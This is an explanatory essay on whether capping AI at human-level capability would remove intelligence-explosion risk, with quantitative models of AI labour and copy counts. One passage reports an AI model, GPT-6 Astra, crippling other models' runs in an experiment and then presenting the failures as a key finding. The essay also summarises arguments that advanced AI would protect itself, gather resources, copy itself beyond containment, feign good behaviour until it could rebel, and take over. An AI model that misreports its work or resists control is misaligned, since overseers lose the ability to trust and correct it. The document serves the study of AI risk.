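# Human-level AI without self-improvement: would a ceiling on capability remove the risk of an intelligence explosion?

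## The scenario and where it came from

Human-level AI can do roughly the intellectual work a person can do, with no large lead over the best people in most fields. Many writers treat it as a stage on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In a less familiar scenario, AI reaches roughly human ability and a ceiling keeps it there, for decades or permanently. The ceiling may be technical, if nobody can work out how to build anything better, or legal, if governments forbid it.

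Interest in such a ceiling comes largely from fear of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace and far surpasses human ability. If AI cannot get much past human ability, that process appears unable to go far. Several writers have argued that serious dangers would still remain.

### Good's argument

The worry is nearly as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's prediction of 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. Muehlhauser dates the first version of the explosion argument to 1959 and credits it to Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War. The version that people still quote came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent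 Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

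Good did not spell out the repetition in step 4, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that it is implicit in his argument. Good also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers tend to drop this condition. Good's paper was still hopeful, and its opening sentence made human survival depend on building such a machine early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

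Good had considered a machine that stops at human level, and dismissed the idea. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that nobody would bother to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can already produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that double the money would buy ultraintelligence. On that view, AI would pass through human level quickly. Bowden's argument is also weaker now because, once someone has trained an AI model, running another copy costs only the price of the computers, which is far less than the cost of raising and educating another person. Human-level AI could therefore be well worth building even if nothing better ever followed.

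In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) put Good's reasoning into premises, which show where a ceiling on capability would affect the argument. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Good's reasoning supports the last premise and relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

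A ceiling on capability blocks the step from AI to AI+ in Chalmers's argument. He qualified every premise with the words "absent defeaters", where a defeater is a disaster, a lack of will or active prevention that keeps intelligent systems from using an ability they have. A technical ceiling would make the premise that AI will lead to AI+ false. A legal ceiling is a defeater, so it leaves that premise true. The ability to build AI+ still exists, and people must keep refusing to use it.

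### What counts as self-improvement

An AI system improves when it gets better at reaching its goals, including when engineers retrain it. It self-improves when it makes the change itself. Self-improvement is recursive when the system uses the results of earlier changes to make later ones. A program that obtains twice as many computers and then continues its task has improved itself once. A program that rewrites its own code, becomes a better programmer, and uses the added skill on the next rewrite is improving recursively. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reserved it for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve rather than its performance on some task.

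The word "self" in "self-improvement" can mislead. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term to any process in which AI helps with AI research and the resulting systems help more, with "self" describing only the structure of the process. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise includes an AI that builds an entirely new system. The loop can also include people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an arrangement of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers in which the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The same paper cautions that AI that merely assists researchers is not yet a sustained loop with little human direction.

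An intelligence explosion is the accelerating growth in capability that recursive self-improvement might produce, though how much acceleration the term requires is less settled. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines the explosion as exponential growth in capability, with each AI developing a more advanced one faster than the last, and finds researchers divided over whether it will happen. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks exponential growth is often too slow to deserve the name. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that intelligence doubling every two years would still take twenty. Most authors therefore mean steeper growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad cites, the first doubling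 of intelligence takes seven and a half months, but a thousandfold gain takes only 17.9, and the curve heads to infinity as month 18 ends.

A ceiling on capability and an absence of self-improvement are different things, although discussions of the scenario tend to combine them. AI could improve itself until it reached a ceiling, or it could pass human level without ever improving itself because human engineers kept making it better.

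### Why people equate AI risk with the explosion

Some of the people most worried about AI described the danger in Good's terms from the start. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the aim of their organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), as reducing "the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". The best-known argument for existential risk from AI, which Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, also begins with the explosion. It adds the claims that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself and gather resources. In this argument, the explosion is the reason to expect one system to become so much more powerful than every rival, human or artificial, that it could impose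 its will on the world.

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found the same dependence in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The book assumes a sudden jump in capability, and three of its main conclusions depend on it: that a single system could come to dominate, that nobody could correct its goals by trial and error, and that it might behave well until it was strong enough to rebel. Later writers, including Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, dropped this assumption. They feared that AI systems with the wrong goals would spread through the economy and that human values would gradually lose influence over events. According to a summary posted in reply to Adamczewski, the older argument depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, while the newer one depends on the gap between AI and people. A ceiling on capability narrows both gaps, at least in individual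 ability, so any remaining danger has to come from something else, such as the number of systems, their speed, or what people let them control.

Sceptics have often agreed that the risk from AI depends on an intelligence explosion, and concluded that the risk is negligible because an explosion is unlikely. Others rejected the comparison to a chain reaction but still focused on the explosion. Dietterich (2015), a computer scientist, argued in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* that talk of chain reactions misdescribes the risks of AI, because an explosion would not happen by accident. A system would have to run experiments on the world, discover structures that make hard problems easier, use them to design new computing devices and algorithms, and then give those the autonomy and resources to repeat the cycle. Dietterich thought the danger lay in granting autonomy, and proposed limiting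 the resources that an automated designer can pass on. Such limits might well prevent an explosion, but they do little about a human-level system that causes harm without ever designing a successor.

### The scenario in Turchin and Denkenberger's classification

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts several dozen possible disasters by how capable the AI is when they happen. Its baseline runs from narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks, through "young AI", which is somewhat more capable than most people, to a mature AI that rules the world. Section 3.5 departs from this baseline with a scenario in which human-level AI arrives, but technical difficulty or a permanent ban postpones anything superhuman.

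Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that human-level AI might arrive by brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain, also called an upload. This route makes a technical ceiling easier to picture. Chalmers observed that a more faithful emulation of a brain is not a more intelligent one, so the method that reaches human level does not obviously lead beyond it. He added that emulations on fast hardware might still help researchers find a method that does. Turchin and Denkenberger also mention what Christiano called "prosaic AI", a combination of existing techniques, mainly neural networks. They expected it to have limited ability to improve itself.

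Many of the dangers that remain are ones they had already listed for narrow AI:

- **AI viruses.** Malicious software could model its surroundings, adapt to many kinds of hardware and write messages that trick people into installing it. Turchin and Denkenberger doubted that a virus affecting one domain could cause extinction; that would take many viruses at once, or one able to infect almost every computer. They also thought the threat would grow if superintelligence came late, once dangerous hardware was widespread.
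- **Faster dangerous science.** AI could speed up work on weapons of mass destruction, for instance by helping someone to design pathogens.
- **A robotic economy that replaces people.** Human labour could lose its value and the population dwindle, leaving humanity something like an endangered species in about a century.
- **A repressive state.** A very large AI system could merge with a government, which would then no longer need its people.

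They add a stranger possibility, though they rate its risk as low. If the simulations behaved like people but felt nothing, a civilisation that had uploaded everyone would look happy but contain no experience. In neighbouring sections of the paper, they also consider that AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, without much self-improvement, and that delaying superintelligence would leave other catastrophes unprevented.

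Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, and they exclude ordinary technological unemployment. They list the robotic economy as a way humanity could slowly disappear. But section 3.5 is only a few paragraphs long, and they leave the relative probability of their scenarios to future work, so the paper establishes little more than that these dangers are conceivable. They also expected AI risk to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when AI takes global power. By their estimate, a ceiling on capability would therefore remove much of the most dangerous period, if it held.

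### Krakovna's six reasons

Three years earlier, the machine learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna had made a bolder claim in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015). She considered an explosion relatively likely, but expected general AI to be an existential risk even if an explosion were certain never to happen, and gave six reasons.

Researchers, companies and governments have incentives to build the most powerful AI they can as fast as they can, and there is no particular reason to think that human intelligence is a natural stopping point. Sufficiently advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals, since more computers would help with almost any goal. Machines also do what their designers asked for, which may differ from what the designers wanted. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant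 to design an oscillator instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. Human values are hard to specify in code, and an optimiser may push anything the specification leaves out to an extreme. Even a system that understood human values perfectly might not adopt them, just as people understand the "goals" of evolution but eat sugar anyway. Containment is also hard, because a general AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of machines.

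Krakovna also disputed the claim that slow progress would let people stay in control. She argued that academia and governments respond slowly, so AI that reached human or superhuman level over months or years could still outpace them.

Krakovna's scenario is not quite the same as a ceiling, though, because it rules out the explosion but lets AI surpass human ability through ordinary engineering. Her point about incentives is largely an argument that no ceiling would hold. The difficulties with goals and values also apply to a human-level system, as does the containment problem, which she considered serious even with present-day computer viruses. The scale of the harm carries over less easily.

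Thorstad commends attempts to argue for existential risk without an intelligence explosion, but says they take on burdens that the original argument avoided. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete and people have time to react, so it is harder to see how any system could take control. If the systems lack extraordinary powers, proponents have to show in detail how hacking, money and influence could permanently ruin humanity, when even the deliberate misuse of every nuclear weapon probably wouldn't. Thorstad's other objection, that a distant threat gives little reason to act now, doesn't apply to this scenario because human-level AI has already arrived. His demand for a detailed route to catastrophe is fair, and neither Krakovna's essay nor section 3.5 provides one.

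### Three separate questions

Disputes about a ceiling tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

Good's guess that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as human-level AI is a reason to doubt that a ceiling on capability can exist, as are the incentives that Krakovna describes. Neither settles whether there is a technical barrier near human level, or whether governments could enforce a limit that their own laboratories were able to exceed.

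A ceiling on capability rules out ever more intelligent individual systems by definition, but it does not obviously limit how fast systems think or how many of them there are. Chalmers treats growth in the speed of thinking as logically independent of growth in intelligence, and he notes that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had also discussed a rapidly increasing population of artificial AI researchers.

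AI could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. Suppose a ban holds perfectly and no AI ever surpasses the best human scientist. A government could still replace its soldiers and officials with millions of copies of a system at that level.

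## What "human level" means and what a ceiling would cap

"Human level" can refer to several standards, and an AI system can meet one while falling well short of another. The lowest is Chalmers's standard, the ability of an average person, who cannot prove new theorems or design a computer chip. A more demanding standard is the ability of an expert in each field. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. No human meets that standard, since nobody is good at tax law, structural engineering and Finnish translation all at once.

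Matching all experts together would be harder still, because the system would have to do whatever the world's specialists can do by dividing up the work. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* defines superintelligence as exceeding the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains, and a system that could replace the whole scientific community would probably qualify. The last common meaning is commercial. AI is at human level in this sense if a company could hire it as a remote worker and accept the results.

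The arguments about a ceiling rely on different meanings of "human level". Good's argument needs expertise in only one field, the design of AI. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, suggested that self-improvement could begin in a system that writes code well but lacks general intelligence. Fears about dangerous science also concern peak ability in a few fields, where even an unreliable system may be dangerous enough because its user can discard the failures. Replacing human labour requires the remote worker, who has to be dependable on ordinary tasks and cheaper than a person. A government that wants to do without its officials needs much the same, and average ability would be enough for many of the posts. Takeover would require more of the AI systems, which would need expert skill in several areas, such as hacking and persuasion, and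 enough reliability to carry out a long plan without revealing it. None of these arguments requires one system that matches all experts together, although many expert-level systems working together might come close to that.

### AI in late 2026

In parts of mathematics, AI has passed the level of individual experts. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Two months before the Riemann proof, the rival company OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

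Some tests also show AI at or above human level. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 98 percent for the model on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The model also used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games. The foundation that runs the test called this effectively human-level performance, though only on that test.

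Models at this level still get some questions wrong that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers first wrote seed questions that each tested a single ability. They kept a seed only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and reviewers agreed that it was simple, needed no special knowledge and would make a model's failure look absurd. They then built families of four related questions from the seeds.

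The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the exam's questions correctly on a single attempt. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on text. The exam deliberately samples known weak spots, so errors should be rarer on everyday questions. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also mentions significant progress by models on the exam over the previous six months.

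Small error rates matter more in a long job than in a quiz. If a system gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete four steps without a mistake 89 percent of the time, but fifty steps only 22 percent of the time. A system that checks its own work can do better, provided it notices its mistakes.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models directly on long jobs by giving them its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100 percent would mean that it could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra,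 averaged 65 percent. They added that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

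Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, again, none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. Yet the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). So two systems with similar overall scores can differ considerably in how useful they are at work.

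Epoch is one small organisation, and its test has a built-in bias against the models. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once AI masters them will always make AI look unready.

The Remote Labor Index is a broader test of whether AI can do a remote worker's job. It consists of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a professional delivered. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the share of projects on which the best AI did at least as well rose from 2.5 to 16.1 percent in about eight months. The 16.1 percent is for Claude Fable 5, which predates Fable 5.2, so the best AI's share is probably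 already higher.

One Useful Thing calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning that it reaches expert level at many tasks but does parts of them much worse than people do. The professor of entrepreneurship who writes One Useful Thing asked the model to find an open question in the field and write a research paper about it. The model chose a good question, found data on what happened when Colorado and the United Kingdom changed their company registration fees, and produced better work than the professor would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. thezvi similarly complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wants.

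Whether human-level AI has arrived therefore depends on the standard. AI already matches the average person on most questions that such a person can answer. Whether it matches an individual expert is less clear and varies by field. Epoch's results suggest that AI cannot yet do a remote worker's job unsupervised, although the gap is closing quickly.

### Could every skill level off together?

Turchin gave a reason to distrust any single measure of AI capability, including the line that discussions of a ceiling often picture rising to human level and then going flat. In Turchin's example, one AI completes ten out of ten tasks of difficulty 100, while another completes nine out of ten tasks of difficulty 110 and fails badly on the tenth. Their average performance is about the same, but the first would make a better driver and the second a better scientist. Turchin concluded that a proper measure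 of intelligence would give the probability of success on every possible task.

On that view, a plateau at human level across all skills would be a strange coincidence. Computers passed people at arithmetic decades ago, and current models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A ceiling that kept every skill at human level would now have to remove some abilities that AI already has. A common cause, such as dependence on human examples, might hold many skills near the human level, but it has not held back AI in mathematics.

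Two less tidy kinds of ceiling make more sense. Progress might stop in every skill at about the same time, leaving AI's abilities as uneven as they are now. Or it might stop only in a skill that much other work depends on, such as judging which research questions are worth asking. AI could then keep getting better at proofs without becoming much more useful overall.

Both pictures fit the definition of human-level AI as having no large lead over the best people in *most* fields. In both, AI under a ceiling could remain superhuman in some fields indefinitely. The consequences may be mild if one of those fields is mathematics, but if one is finding flaws in software, a ceiling that looks reassuring when capability is averaged across fields could leave open one of the likelier routes to takeover.

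### Speed, numbers and quality

A remarkable result does not by itself show that AI thinks better than people do, because a large enough amount of ordinary thinking might have produced it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields.
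- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

Bostrom doubted that quantity could always make up for quality. He thought an office building full of hacks probably could not have written *In Search of Lost Time*, as one writer of genius did. He also thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually create the others. This would be false under a technical ceiling on quality, because fast or numerous minds would have no better design to find.

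Suppose a ceiling keeps AI from ever surpassing a good expert, and a company runs 10,000 coordinated copies of it at 50 times human speed. A human expert works about 2,000 hours a year. A copy can run day and night, so in a calendar year it does 8,760 × 50 = 438,000 hours of thinking, or about 219 working years. All 10,000 copies do about 2.2 million working years. One copy can also complete ten working years of continuous thought in 17 days, even if every step depends on the one before, which a larger workforce at human speed could not do.

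Those totals exaggerate what the copies would achieve, because most projects include steps that have to happen in order. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the gain from dividing work among *N* workers as

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*),

where *s* is the share of the work that nobody can divide. If *s* is 5 percent, 10,000 copies finish only about 20 times sooner than one copy would. Multiplied by their speed, that makes them about 1,000 times faster than a single human expert, which is a very long way below 500,000.

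Waiting for the outside world reduces the gain much further. If a ten-year project includes a year of growing cells or waiting for replies, it still takes at least a year no matter how fast the copies think.

How close the copies come to these limits depends on how they divide the work, pass on results and catch mistakes. Turchin observed that different AIs can find one another's errors because they fail in different ways. But copies of one model, unlike the members of a human team, are likely to share the same blind spots, so a second opinion from another copy is worth less than one from a different expert.

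OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is a real case of about the same size. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves) found the solution in 88 hours. That comes to 880,000 agent-hours. If an agent does as much in an hour as a mathematician, this equals 440 working years of effort. If it works 50 times as fast, the total is 22,000 years.

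The comparison with the imaginary company is loose. Mathematics suits a crowd of agents unusually well because nobody has to wait for an experiment and a computer can check the result. The individual agents may also have been better than most experts, in which case the result is weak evidence of what a crowd of merely good experts could do. The source of the method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the agents contributed a huge amount of skilled labour but less of the original idea.

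The number 10,000 is not especially large either. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

### Turchin's "mild superintelligence"

Turchin argued in 2018 that AI could reach "mild superintelligence", roughly the combined intelligence of all humanity, by combining many separate improvements without recursive self-improvement.

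Turchin counts around thirty ways an AI could improve, such as obtaining better hardware, learning more, rewriting its code, running more copies of itself or getting help from people. He expects diminishing returns from each, but thinks the gains could multiply, so that a twofold improvement followed by a threefold one makes a system six times better. He also proposes that a weaker intelligence can often solve the same problems as a stronger one if it has more time. And he points out that humanity as a whole, working over a long period, is far more intelligent than any individual, so intelligence above the level of a single person must be possible.

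The total depends mostly on the assumption that the gains multiply. If thirty improvements each double performance, they multiply to a factor of about a billion, but if each adds only as much as the original system could do, the total is 31. Real gains would often overlap, since neither faster chips nor additional copies help a project that is waiting for an experiment. If intelligence is a spread of abilities over many tasks, as Turchin describes it, it is also unclear what being six times more intelligent would mean.

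He concedes that extra time cannot replace ability on every task, and that an AI would have to test its improvements, which is slow. Confirming that a new chess program is 1 percent better than the old one takes more than 10,000 games between them, and more complex systems need far more testing. The process also probably would not stay free of recursion for long, because an AI that obtains more hardware and uses it to learn faster is already building on an earlier improvement.

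The more modest version of Turchin's claim is more plausible. A large, well-organised population of expert-level systems could outperform any human institution at work that divides easily and needs little contact with the physical world. That would be collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, at least for that kind of work, even if no single system were smarter than a person.

### Which quantities a ceiling limits

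What AI can do under a ceiling depends on four things: the quality of each system's thinking, its speed, the number of copies, and how well they are organised. The table lists several kinds of limit and shows which of the four each would affect. A cap on hardware is a useful comparison, though it is not strictly a ceiling because it does not set a limit for any single system. Training compute is the total arithmetic that a developer uses to train a model.

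| Limit | Quality | Speed | Number | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical barrier to better thinking | Yes | No | No | No |
| Legal limit on training compute | Partly | No | No | No |
| Ban on models that pass a capability test | In the skills it covers | Only if the test is timed | No | Only if it covers teams |
| Cap on total computing hardware | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

A limit on training compute only partly restricts quality, because better methods can get more ability out of the same compute. A cap on hardware makes the owner of the chips choose between running a few copies quickly and running many copies slowly.

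A legal ceiling would also have to define what counts as a single system. A ceiling at the level of the best human mathematician would have forbidden OpenAI's project if its 10,000 agents count as one system, but might have allowed it if they count separately and no agent was better than that mathematician on its own.

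## Whether an explosion could continue under a ceiling

An intelligence explosion requires four things to be true:

1. AI can do AI research.
2. That research leaves AI able to do more research than before.
3. Each round of gains outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next one.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, holds the process back.

In step 2, Good and Chalmers meant improvements in how well AI thinks. A ceiling on quality rules these out, but AI can still do more research without any copy being smarter than the last. Researchers can reduce the computing power each copy needs, so that the same chips run more copies. They can also design better chips, or build robots that make chips in greater numbers.

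*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that much of the recent modelling already describes this case, because it assumes that AI researchers are about as able as human ones and that only their efficiency grows. The paper calls the result a "labour explosion". The term fits an explosion under a ceiling, since the total amount of thinking grows while each thinker's ability stays the same.

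### Could AI at the ceiling do the research?

Step 1 depends on where the ceiling is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for its own work. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

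If AI stopped improving while people still had to do even a small part of the research, that part would come to limit the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this by dividing AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on them. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, then even with unlimited computing power total research cannot exceed

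*L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)),

where *L* is what the human researchers would produce alone, and *σ* measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for *σ*, AI that can do half the tasks raises research at most sixfold, and AI that can do 90 percent of them raises it at most 370-fold. If extra work on one task cannot make up for another at all (*σ* = 0), the limit at 90 percent is only tenfold. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* arrives at the same tenfold figure by simply supposing that each researcher can now cover ten times as much ground.

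These are one-off gains. If *α* stays below 1, research would approach the limit and then stop growing, however cheap the copies became. If AI at the ceiling can do everything a good researcher does, the limit disappears and only efficiency matters. Tadepalli warns that the model is not designed for full automation, but models that assume full automation have the same condition on efficiency.

### How many copies existing chips could run

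The best-known estimate of the possible number of AI workers is in Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have enough chips to run a great many copies. Karnofsky used figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates AI's computing needs by comparison with the brain. He assumed that training would take 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP) and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

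An error in either assumption changes the estimate by the same factor. The compute assumed for running each copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using the central estimate instead would cut the total to about 32 million copies. If human-level AI took only 10^27 FLOP to train, the original assumption about running compute would give about 320,000 copies. The estimate could also be too low. Karnofsky notes that using all of Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher figure than his, because they also imply that training takes much more compute. And if the training run lasted three months instead of a year, the chips used for it could run over a billion copies at once.

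The calculation also assumes a fixed cost for running each copy. Current models do better on hard problems when they use more computation to reason, so a copy working at expert level may cost far more to run than one that answers immediately.

Chan and colleagues' estimate is more useful now because it is based on real chips. They calculate that one leading developer's existing computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI does expert-level research at about today's running costs. Such a company employs only thousands of researchers. The estimate is roughly a hundred times below Karnofsky's figure, although it is a minimum and counts equivalent researchers instead of copies. Epoch AI's much higher bound on the number of agents assumes cheap models, so it is little help in estimating capacity for expert research.

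Research is hard to divide up, so millions of copies of a human-level AI would not make it a thousand times faster. But they would be a very large starting population, and they could work first on increasing their own number.

### Making each copy cheaper to run

Whether feedback produces acceleration depends on how much each round of research adds to the resources for the next. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a manufacturer with production costs of $10 million a year that spends $5 million on research and becomes 3 percent more efficient. The improvement saves $300,000 a year, so it takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and cannot fund ever-increasing research.

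A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that the amount of hardware is fixed, that copies of equal ability do all the research, and that they work only on running more copies per chip. Let *A* be the number of copies per chip and *R* the total research done so far, and assume that

*A* is proportional to *R*^*r*.

The exponent *r* is the number of times *A* doubles when *R* doubles. To double *A*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many copies are now doing the work, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

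2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. At *r* = 1, the extra difficulty and the extra workers cancel out, and every doubling takes the same time. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer.

Suppose the number of copies first doubles in six months. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the one before, and ten doublings, which multiply the number of copies by about 1,000, take about 3 years. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before, and ten take about 12 years.

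Six months is close to the present pace. According to Tadepalli's preferred source, better algorithms cut the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance by a factor of 3.2 a year, so that cost halves about every seven months. People still do much of that research. With millions of AIs doing it, the first doubling might take far less time. If it took 18 days, ten doublings would take about 4 months at *r* = 1.2 and 15 months at *r* = 0.8. So even a process that slows down from the start could multiply the workforce a thousandfold in little more than a year, which can be overlooked in the debate over whether *r* exceeds 1.

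Taken literally, the model at *r* = 1.2 fits infinitely many doublings into about four and a half years. That cannot happen, because a human-level mind needs some minimum amount of computation, though nobody knows how much. If a copy initially needs 10^14 operations per second, ten doublings would reduce that to about 10^11, which a laptop can manage. Ten more would reduce it to about 10^8, roughly the power of a 1990s desktop computer, and it would be very surprising if that were enough.

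Progress would slow well before AI reached the minimum compute needed for human-level ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level code that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency and so can improve at most twofold. A ceiling would also end the explosion sooner. Without one, developers who ran out of ways to run existing AIs on less compute could use the compute they had freed to build smarter ones.

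Growth is also limited by the time each round of improvement takes, known as the generation time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the model at *r* = 1.2, each doubling from the eighth onwards takes less than three months. If every doubling needed at least three months for its own training run, growth could not reach infinity at a finite date, but the first ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would still take only about 3.3 years instead of 3.1.

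### How large is *r*?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The table shows central estimates that Tadepalli made or collected and, for each, how long ten doublings would take in the model above if the first took six months.

| Field | *r* | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 10 years |
| AI efficiency, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 4 years |
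| Computer vision | 1.26 | 3 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.7 years |

The central estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli's own estimate of 1.07 has a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. Ten doublings would take about a year and a half at the top of that range and almost 1,800 years at the bottom. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, *r* for efficiency exceeded 1 in 56 percent of cases, though that is not the probability of an explosion. Chan and colleagues rely on the higher estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else limited AI progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

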